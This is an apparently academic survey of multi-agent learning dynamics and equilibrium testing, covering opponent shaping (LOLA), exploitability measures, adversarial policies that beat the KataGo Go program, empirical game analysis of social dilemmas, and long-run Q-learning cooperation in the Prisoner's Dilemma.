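Independent gradient learners have no incentive to influence how their partner learns. An agent that reciprocated would gradually teach its partner to cooperate, but an independent learner computes its gradient as if the partner's policy were fixed. The gradient therefore includes the loss from cooperating with a partner that does not reciprocate, but none of the later benefit from teaching it to cooperate.

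Cooperation may not last even when learners start above the threshold. There, the gradient pushes them to cooperate after every outcome, including a defection, which weakens the punishment that made cooperation worthwhile. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports an experiment of this kind with agents that can condition their choices on each other's policies. Naive learners that started near a reciprocating policy cooperated at high levels at first, but became more forgiving than that policy.

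### Learning that anticipates the opponent's update

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule and left the game as it was. In their method, known as LOLA, an agent predicts its partner's next gradient step and maximises the payoff it would get after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

This adds a term to the agent's gradient. The term multiplies how much the agent's payoff depends on the partner's parameters by how a change in the agent's parameters would redirect the partner's learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that reciprocates more strongly makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner. The partner's next update then moves it towards cooperation, which is worth 2 a round to the agent. The extra term therefore favours reciprocity even if the partner doesn't yet reciprocate.

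| Pair, with exact gradients | Play matching tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary gradient learners | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | 81.0% | −1.06 |

When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA was less reliable, with 66.4% tit-for-tat and an average of −1.17. Both permanent defection and reciprocity are equilibria of this game. Since the payoffs, memory and discount factor were the same for both kinds of pairs, the learning rule determined which equilibrium they reached.

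LOLA also removes the circling in the xy game. Its extra terms there are −ηx and −ηy, where η is the assumed size of the partner's step. Symplectic gradient adjustment makes the same correction. In repeated matching pennies, Foerster and colleagues found equilibrium play in 98.8% of cases with LOLA and in none with ordinary learners.

Foerster and colleagues then paired different learning rules. When LOLA played an ordinary learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Two ordinary learners get −1.99 each and two LOLA learners −1.04 each, so a player does better with LOLA whichever of these two rules its partner uses. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which anticipates a LOLA step by its partner, got only −1.17 against LOLA. Mutual LOLA is therefore an equilibrium among these three algorithms, though they left open whether a broader search would find a rule that exploits it.

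LOLA has its own weaknesses. *COLA* (2022) notes that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA agents predict each other wrongly. LOLA's extra term can also be nonzero at a stable equilibrium and push the agents away from it. The original method needs the partner's parameters and payoffs. In a grid game where agents should leave coins of the other's colour alone, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to their partner's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour.

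Later methods learn from experience how to influence a partner, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to language models. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to serve as an agent's update rule. In use, the network reads only its own agent's experience and payoff table. When this agent played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary gradient learner, each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent with the trained network in 16.4%.

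When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the exploiting agent's final policy frozen from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. It had cooperated earlier because the exploiting agent's policy kept changing, so anyone who analysed only the final policies would have missed the cause.

Two copies of the discovered rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, and pairs from separate training runs cooperated at similar rates. These results are weaker evidence for self-interested cooperation than they seem, because when copies met during training, Lee and colleagues gave each one the average of both payoffs, which directly rewards mutual cooperation.

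### Limits on every learning rule

No better rule can remove all of these difficulties. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs but not on the others' payoffs. Independent gradient ascent is uncoupled, but LOLA is not. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that ignores past play leads to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that Hart and Mas-Colell later found an uncoupled procedure that uses randomness to reach approximate equilibria.

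Milionis and colleagues proved an impossibility result that applies even if the players know each other's payoffs. It covers every deterministic rule in which the next strategies depend continuously on the current ones and on nothing else. Their example is this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

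Six of the nine outcomes are equilibria, and so are the mixtures between neighbouring ones. Together they form a closed loop: row 1 with column 1, row 1 with column 3, row 2 with column 3, row 2 with column 2, row 3 with column 2, row 3 with column 1, and back to the start. The space of all mixed strategies has no hole, so no continuous flow can shrink all of it onto this loop. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere.

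The argument relies on ties, such as rows 1 and 3 being equally good against column 1. A game is called degenerate if some strategy has more best responses than the number of actions it mixes. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for any such game Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works, in which play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium and stops only at equilibria. They also extended the impossibility result to approximate equilibria. This version covers a range of non-degenerate games close to the example, but it rules out only an exact match between the places where play can keep returning and the full set of approximate equilibria.

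Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the original theorem depends on its definition of convergence. That definition requires uniform convergence to a whole connected set of equilibria, a stronger condition than each path ending at some equilibrium. Under the weaker condition, suitable rules exist for every game.

Biggar and colleagues think the obstacle is instead computation. To move straight towards an equilibrium, the players have to know where it is, and computer scientists don't expect there to be a fast general algorithm for finding one. Biggar and colleagues prove that a fast way to compute even one step of this rule would yield such an algorithm, because the step points along a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. They conjecture that any rule that always converges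 would also yield a fast algorithm if each step were quick to compute, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. The conjecture remains open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Some gradient learners have a general guarantee about regret, though not about reaching a Nash equilibrium. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that if a player updates its mixed strategy by gradient ascent, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, it does as well in the long run as the best fixed action in hindsight, whatever the other players do. When all players use this or another no-regret rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

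In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this guarantee gives a numerical limit on how long memoryless agents can cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each round of mutual cooperation adds 2 to a player's regret for not having defected. Over T rounds with exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2√T), total regret is at most 2√T. The expected number of rounds of mutual cooperation is therefore at most √T, or 1,000 in a million, whatever the players' initial strategies.

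Gradient ascent on the log-odds has no such limit. With a step size of 0.01, the pair that starts with a cooperation probability of 0.9999 would still be cooperating more often than not after 500,000 rounds, whereas a limit of √T would be only about 700 rounds of mutual cooperation in that time.

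## Checking whether any agent could gain by deviating

The learning rules discussed so far can lead agents to an equilibrium, keep them circling around one, or leave them somewhere else. To find out which has happened in an experiment, researchers can apply the definition of Nash equilibrium. They pick one agent, hold the others' strategies fixed, and check whether that agent could earn more by changing its own.

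### Exploitability

For agent i, the largest possible gain is

gᵢ = max uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the agent's current strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and the maximum is over every strategy s′ the agent could use instead. With n agents,

exploitability = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Suppose that in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player cooperates with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The first player earns 1.65 on average and would earn 3 by always defecting, a gain of 1.35. The second earns 3.65 and would earn 4.6 by always defecting, a gain of 0.95. Exploitability is the average of the two gains, 1.15.

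Other work combines the gains differently. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) uses the sum, like the gap in the discussion of fictitious play. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, use the largest single gain, which is also the smallest tolerance at which the strategies count as an approximate equilibrium. The same two players therefore score 2.3 with the sum, 1.15 with the average and 1.35 with the largest gain.

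In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs add up to zero, so exploitability is what an opponent that responds optimally to their strategies would win on average if it played each role half the time. If both players of Rock-Paper-Scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, such an opponent would always choose paper and win 0.25 per round on average.

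### Training a new agent against frozen ones

Nobody can list every alternative to a neural network's policy, but a learning algorithm can search among them. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the result an approximate best response. The test works as follows:

1. Freeze all the agents' policies and measure each agent's average reward.
2. Replace one agent with a new one, and train it for the same reward while the others stay frozen.
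3. Measure the new agent's reward in fresh games and subtract the original agent's.
4. Repeat this for every agent.

Because the other agents no longer learn, the new agent can be trained with any single-agent method. A frozen partner whose policy has memory can still punish defection, because it reacts to what the new agent does. The test therefore covers equilibria of the repeated game, as long as the test games have the same length and discount factor as the original ones. If the test games are too short, they end before punishment can outweigh the gain from defecting, and defection looks more profitable than it is.

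Timbers and colleagues checked the method in small games where they could compute the exact best response. Against agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method, it found 97% of the total possible gain in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. It was much slower than the exact calculation, taking 150 seconds in Leduc poker rather than 30 microseconds.

If the new agent in this test reliably earns more than the original, the original strategies were not an equilibrium, and the measured gain is a lower bound on the most the agent could gain by deviating. If it earns no more, there may be no better strategy, or the search may have missed one.

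Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. They trained a program by self-play with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They then trained a new agent against saved versions of the program. It learned to exploit the version from 50,000 training batches, but not those from 100,000 or more. They think the new agent never won against the later versions, and so had no reward to learn from. The finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so the new agent's failure to exploit it is little evidence that it played close to perfectly.

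### How a search can miss a profitable deviation

One reason is the starting point, because a search that starts from a copy of the agent being replaced can be extremely slow. As the comparison of gradient learners showed, an agent that adjusts its log-odds and starts out almost certain to cooperate can take thousands of units of time to stop cooperating, even though defecting always pays more. Starting from random weights avoids this problem, but in games such as chess a random agent may lose every game at first, so it is worth trying several starting points.

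A search can also miss profitable deviations if it considers only small or brief changes. Suppose an agent always cooperates with a partner that copies its previous move, the discount factor is 0.7, and the payoff for mutual defection is raised from 1 to 2.5. If the agent defects once and then cooperates again, it gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, which is worth 2.1 now, so it ends up 0.1 worse off. If it defects forever, it gains 2 and then loses only 0.5 per round, or about 1.17 in total after discounting, so it ends up 0.83 better off. Experiments that force a pricing algorithm to undercut its rival once can miss profitable deviations that last longer.

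Different search methods also miss different opportunities to gain by deviating. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, the search by Timbers and colleagues found 69% of the possible gain against a policy that always calls, whereas an older method built on poker-specific rules found 99%. Against a policy that plays at random, their search found 99% and the older method found 65%.

Finally, a search may stop before it finds a profitable deviation. A paper that reports finding none should therefore state how much computation the search used, preferably as a share of the computation used to train the original agents.

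### Superhuman Go programs

The best-known case of self-play leaving large weaknesses comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned from self-play over the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. They froze KataGo and trained new agents from random weights to beat it, starting against older, weaker versions so that the early games wouldn't be hopeless.

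Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking it into passing too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. When they stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second round of training, which used 14% as much computation as KataGo's, produced an attacker that exploits a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the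 attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays both colours equally often, a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. Nobody would have guessed from ordinary matches that such a player could beat KataGo, so neither great strength nor long training by self-play is evidence of equilibrium.

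KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, in case the original type of network caused the vulnerability.

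| Program under attack | Where the attacker's training started | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, late 2023, trained on attack positions | Early version of the ring attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Later version of the ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the previous round | 65,536 | 42% |
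| The same | Early version of the ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Early version of the ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The two defences that trained KataGo against attacks worked well against attackers it had already faced, but new or retrained attackers still beat it. The transformer program, trained only on games against itself, also lost most of its games to a retrained ring attacker. Most of the successful attackers used variants of the ring attack, but the first attacker in the table found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the original network type did not cause the vulnerability. They suspect self-play, because a program has little reason to explore such positions when its opponent reasons in the same way.

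The defences did increase the resources an attack needs. A copy of the program would win about half its games against the original, so an attacker that wins only 42% or 4% has found a flaw but not a profitable deviation. These rows refute the claim that the nine-round program is in equilibrium when it searches 512 positions, but not the claim that it is in equilibrium when it searches more.

The nine rounds also show that a failed search for a strong attacker can make an agent look secure when it isn't. The attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. But the final attacker beat all of those versions, even when those versions searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

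### Games small enough for an exact answer

Self-play does not always leave agents this exploitable. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed exploitability exactly in five two-player zero-sum games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act. Storing strategies in a compact form let the researchers calculate an exact best response in about a minute.

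Many researchers had assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods would fail in such games, so they built more complicated algorithms on fictitious play and other procedures with convergence proofs. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms in each game, trying 50 settings per algorithm, then retested the best five settings with new random seeds. In about 7,000 runs, none of the complicated algorithms outperformed the ordinary policy-gradient methods. One policy-gradient method reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. An ideal opponent would have had only a modest advantage over these agents, although they were not in exact equilibrium.

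How close the agents came to equilibrium depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, a hyperparameter that sets how strongly training rewards an agent for acting randomly. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Timbers and colleagues had used default settings for the policy-gradient agent they trained in Leduc poker, and it was slightly more exploitable than a player that chooses at random. The same family of learning rules can therefore end up near equilibrium or far from it, depending on the settings and the game.

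Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each complicated algorithm, and that all the methods seemed likely to improve with longer training.

### Treating trained policies as actions

Another approach, empirical game analysis, replaces a large game with a small one. Researchers choose a few policies, let them play each other in every combination, and record the average rewards in a payoff table. They then solve this smaller game, treating each policy as a single action.

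Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders in three successive auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the next item would add to the value of its purchases. When all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one that switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so all three using 0.3 is an equilibrium of the game restricted to these fractions. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a switch to 0.4, which earns 50.5, so it remains an equilibrium when 0.4 is allowed. But these results don't show whether a bidder would gain by offering 0.2, or by bidding low at first and higher later.

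This limitation applies to every such table. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) notes that the chosen policies are typically a small slice of all the possible ones, and that measuring the true gain from deviating generally requires a best-response search in the full game. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much can change when one policy is added. With a discount factor of 0.9, the row player's total payoffs are:

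| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If researchers sample only the two unconditional policies, they get another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Adding grim trigger reveals a cooperative equilibrium. Leaving out policies can also create false equilibria. If researchers sample only unconditional cooperation and grim trigger, two unconditional cooperators appear to be in equilibrium, although either could gain 20 by always defecting.

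One remedy is to combine the two methods. Policy-space response oracles, introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), solve the small game, train a new agent to beat the solution, add that agent to the table and repeat. If training finds no agent that can gain, the solution may be an equilibrium of the full game, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the search for such an agent. Rudolph and colleagues tried the original version of this method in five games. In four of them, at least half the settings they tried left agents almost as exploitable as possible.

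### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) applied empirical game analysis to agents that had to learn how to cooperate or defect, rather than choose between two ready-made actions. They trained pairs of independent neural-network Q-learners in two grid games.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no direct reward, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and the reward is higher if both are nearby when one catches it.

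After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired their beams more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when a partner could share in it from further away. Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves, and counted beam use in Gathering and solitary captures in Wolfpack as defection.

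| What they increased | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Amount of stored experience used for learning | Less defection | Less defection |
| Size of the neural network | More defection | Less defection |

Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it had the opposite effect in Gathering, probably because shooting the rival benefits an agent only later. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming is harder to learn than picking apples. They made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill to learn.

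Scarcity and the discount factor are part of the game, so changing them can change its equilibria. The amount of stored experience affects only how the agents learn, and a larger network can express more policies without changing the rules or payoffs. The equilibria of the full game therefore cannot by themselves explain the last two rows of the table. At most, learning may have selected different equilibria in those cases.

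To build payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from training environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from environments with scarce apples and long removals. They played these policies against each other at each level of scarcity and removal time. Most of the tables that presented a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one against a peaceful rival, because it had the apples to itself. It also did better against an aggressive rival, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

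Mutual aggression is the only equilibrium of such a table, but the table omits policies that gather peacefully until attacked and then retaliate. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, which could leave time for punishment, so Gathering may have peaceful equilibria that the analysis could not detect. The companion article *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. The experiments don't establish this, because nobody froze one agent and trained a new one against it.

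### When the environment makes cooperation harder to learn

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is an equilibrium even without repetition. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid. If they reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. The eight versions of the game differ in whether the agents and the stag start in random places, and whether the stag moves randomly or towards the nearest agent.

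In five versions, independent policy-gradient learners often hunted together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged. Yasir and colleagues then removed the reward for foraging during the first half of training. When they restored it, the agents continued to earn far more than foraging could provide. With hunting and foraging policies for the same environments, they could estimate payoff tables. In the version where only the stag's movement was random, a player's average rewards were:

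| | Partner uses a hunting policy | Partner uses a foraging policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunting policy** | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| **Foraging policy** | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria of this table. The foragers earned slightly less than 2 each and seemed only to lose when they deviated from foraging, so Yasir and colleagues inferred that they had reached an equilibrium of the full game. This is weaker evidence than a search for the best response to a forager whose policy is held fixed. Their special training does not refute the claim, because it changed both agents together, and a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one agent changing alone.

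They call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium. By the usual definition, from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Here that is hunting, which averages 7.9 against 2.0 for foraging. Hunting does better whenever the partner hunts more than about 10% of the time, so the payoffs in the table give little reason to expect foraging. A more likely reason agents forage is that, when untrained, they rarely catch a randomly moving stag together, and they learn to forage before they find out what hunting is worth.

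## Checking whether the behaviour survives longer training

A search for profitable deviations examines the agents' policies at one moment. Training the same agents for longer tests whether learning keeps those policies in place, but it is hard to know how much longer to train. The two Q-learners in the opening example began to cooperate reliably within a few hundred rounds and stopped cooperating after about two million. An experimenter who ran them for a hundred times as long as they took to settle would still have seen only cooperation.

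### Why the cooperation lasted two million rounds

Goll and colleagues gave both agents a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. At the start, one agent cooperated with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. Both soon cooperated almost all the time. When this cooperation broke down, one agent defected in nearly every round while the other cooperated in about a quarter of them. Later the agents began to alternate between these roles, and they continued to do so indefinitely.

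While both agents cooperate, each agent's Q-value for cooperating rises towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The correct value for defecting is higher, at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But the Q-value for defecting starts below zero in this run and changes only when the agent defects. As the Q-value for cooperating rises, the agent defects so rarely that its Q-value for defecting stalls far below 17.

The delay depends on the gap g between the two estimates. At temperature 1, the agent defects with probability of about e^(−g), and each defection raises the low estimate by 0.01 × (g + 2). If the partner keeps cooperating, closing the gap takes slightly more than e^g/(0.01 × (g + 2)) rounds on average.

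| Gap between the estimates | Rounds per defection at first | Rounds until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 12.5 | 270,000 | 2 million |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 20 million |

The breakdown looks sudden because defections become more frequent as the gap shrinks. An agent that starts with a gap of 12.5 defects only about five times in the first million rounds, which narrows the gap to 11.8. By then, half the time before the breakdown has passed, with almost no visible change in behaviour. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting all the Q-values, not just the policy, because a slow drift in one of them may be the only sign of instability. In this example, comparing the estimated value of defecting, about 2.5, with its true value, 17, would reveal even more.

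The starting estimates matter too. When Goll and colleagues started the Q-values around 25, the most an agent could earn by defecting forever against a cooperator, the long cooperative phases disappeared. With such high starting values, whichever action an agent takes earns less than estimated, so the agent soon tries the other one.

### Why the agents did not settle afterwards

Agents do not necessarily reach an equilibrium when a metastable phase ends. The only candidate here is the quantal-response equilibrium calculated earlier, in which both agents cooperate with probability 0.23. The discount factor does not affect that probability, but it affects whether learning stays there. Goll and colleagues found that learning returns to this equilibrium after a small disturbance if the discount factor is below about 0.75, but that above this value any difference between the agents grows into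 a lasting oscillation.

Suppose one agent almost always defects. Its partner then earns so little that the partner's Q-values approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and it cooperates with probability 0.27. The first agent's estimate for cooperating is too low, but its occasional cooperative moves slowly raise that estimate. As the first agent cooperates more, the partner's rewards rise. The partner defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises first and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers the first agent's rewards and makes it cooperate more, so the two agents have switched roles.

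A higher discount factor makes these delays more harmful. At 0.8, a lasting change of 1 in the reward eventually changes the value of the best action by 5, and the agent's two estimates adjust at very different speeds. At 0.97, two agents that started with a cooperation probability of 0.9 kept cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run, yet the equations of Goll and colleagues show that this was not a resting point. In such cases, longer training cannot establish whether the behaviour is a resting point, but an analysis of the learning rule can.

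### Opposite conclusions from the same training run

Longer training can also change behaviour several times. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained groups of independent neural-network Q-learners to collect apples on a shared map. At each time step, a collected apple has a 10% chance of growing back if more than four apples are nearby, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. Agents that strip an area therefore get nothing more from it until the game restarts. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

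| If training had stopped after about | What an observer would have seen |
|---|---|
| 900 episodes | Agents rarely fire their beams, and apples remain plentiful |
| 1,500 episodes | Agents exhaust the apples about halfway through an episode |
| 3,900 episodes | Apples last the whole episode, but agents keep removing one another |

At the low point in training, agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. They had all become better at harvesting, which left the apples no time to grow back. They then learned to use a beam to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

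No single phase shows what an equilibrium of the game looks like. Random moves fell from 100% to 10% of all moves during training, so the early abundance reflects both the agents' inexperience and the exploration schedule. A single agent on a small map improved steadily and learned to harvest almost optimally. The collapse therefore came from several agents learning at once.

Perolat and colleagues also estimated how much agents earned with policies that used the beam and with policies that did not. With the policies saved after 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up the beam reduced what everyone else earned. With those saved after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium of this restricted game was for every agent to use it. But the group would have earned the most if seven agents had not used it. When more than five agents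 already went without the beam, each further agent that gave it up now increased what the remaining users earned. The rules were the same at both checkpoints but the policies being compared were different, so an equilibrium estimated from one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

Populations that behave alike partway through training can also end up behaving in opposite ways. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* simulates 2,500 gradient learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. Each agent learns how likely it should be to cooperate after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. In every population, the probability of cooperating after a defection first fell almost to zero. Agents with equal learning rates then learned to defect unconditionally, while those with sufficiently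 varied rates learned to cooperate almost every time after their partner cooperated and about half the time after it defected.

The two cases can be distinguished by how much more likely agents were to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, but not by how forgiving they were at the intermediate stage. Cooperating gives an agent a higher payoff than defecting only if this difference is above 0.5 in its partner, and slow learners still had large differences when the population became unforgiving.

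### The long run when exploration never stops

Meylahn and Schäfer study agents that never stop exploring. They define long-run behaviour as the share of time the agents spend in each pair of strategies. With a memory of one round, each agent has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs.

For each combination of settings, Meylahn and Schäfer ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds from different starting Q-values. One run started with all values at the highest possible level and another with all values at the lowest. Five started with random values, and three with the correct values for one of the game's possible equilibria. They then compared the share of time each run spent in five common pairs of strategies. They counted a combination as settled only if these shares differed by less than 0.05 between any two runs.

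Starting some runs at an equilibrium makes this test stricter. If agents that start there stay for most of the 200 million rounds while other agents rarely reach it, the runs give different results. Some combinations remained ambiguous because their shares looked similar but the agents still switched between long stays in different pairs.

Agents often failed the test when they learned slowly and explored rarely, so the main simulations used learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2, and discount factors up to 0.85. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if the learning rate is low enough, agents keep returning to certain pairs of strategies, wherever they start. But at a discount factor of 0.8, the formula in the proof covers only learning rates below about 0.00003. The simulations suggest that the shares of time converge, but this is still a conjecture.

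### When cooperation should dominate

Meylahn and Schäfer then asked when agents would spend more time in win-stay, lose-shift than in mutual defection. Both can be equilibria, but noise may move agents out of one more easily than the other. They measured an equilibrium's stability in the situation where the better action has the smallest advantage over the worse one, because a small error in the Q-values is enough to reverse the agent's choice there.

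Let T, R and P again be the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and let S be the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Without exploration, a single defection from win-stay, lose-shift gains T − R and costs γ(R − P), as before, so the advantage of cooperating is γ(R − P) − (T − R). In permanent mutual defection, the advantage of defecting is P − S. Win-stay, lose-shift is the more stable of the two if its advantage is larger. With exploration rate ε, this condition becomes

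γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

The table applies it to a game with T = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.1.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation (R) | Discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium, no exploration | Discount factor at which it becomes more stable than defection, no exploration | The same, exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
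| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | None below 1 | None below 1 |

The table shows why finding a cooperative equilibrium is not enough to predict cooperation. With R = 0.6, very patient players have no reason to abandon win-stay, lose-shift, yet the formula predicts that learning agents will mostly defect at any discount factor. More exploration also raises the discount factor needed for cooperation, because random moves disrupt cooperation and make its rewards less certain.

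Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs each. They scored its predictions with the macro F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and cannot exceed 0.5 for a rule that always predicts the same outcome. The score was about 0.9 for predicting whether cooperative or uncooperative strategies took up more time, about 0.95 for whether both players defected in more than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both cooperated in at least half.

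The score is lower partly because two win-stay, lose-shift players who explore still spend some time in mutual defection. Rounds in which only one player cooperated were also common near the boundary. The formula is therefore better at predicting when defection stops dominating than when full cooperation begins. It also became less accurate at high discount factors, where 200 million rounds may not have been enough. The agents almost never played grim trigger, the standard example of how punishment sustains cooperation.

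### Equilibria that agents reach too slowly

Even when theory identifies the final outcome, agents may take too long to reach it, as the slow examples of fictitious play showed. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found the same problem in pricing. They studied Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and markets where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Two sellers that don't explore can stay at any shared price forever. If they explore at a constant rate, the share of time they spend away from the Nash equilibrium shrinks to zero as that rate approaches zero.

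Their proof compares how many exploratory moves it takes to leave each resting point. From any resting point other than the Nash equilibrium, one well-chosen exploratory move can bring the agents closer to the equilibrium. Leaving the Nash equilibrium takes at least two exploratory moves, with the second coming before the agents recover from the first. When exploration is rare, two exploratory moves close together are much rarer than one.

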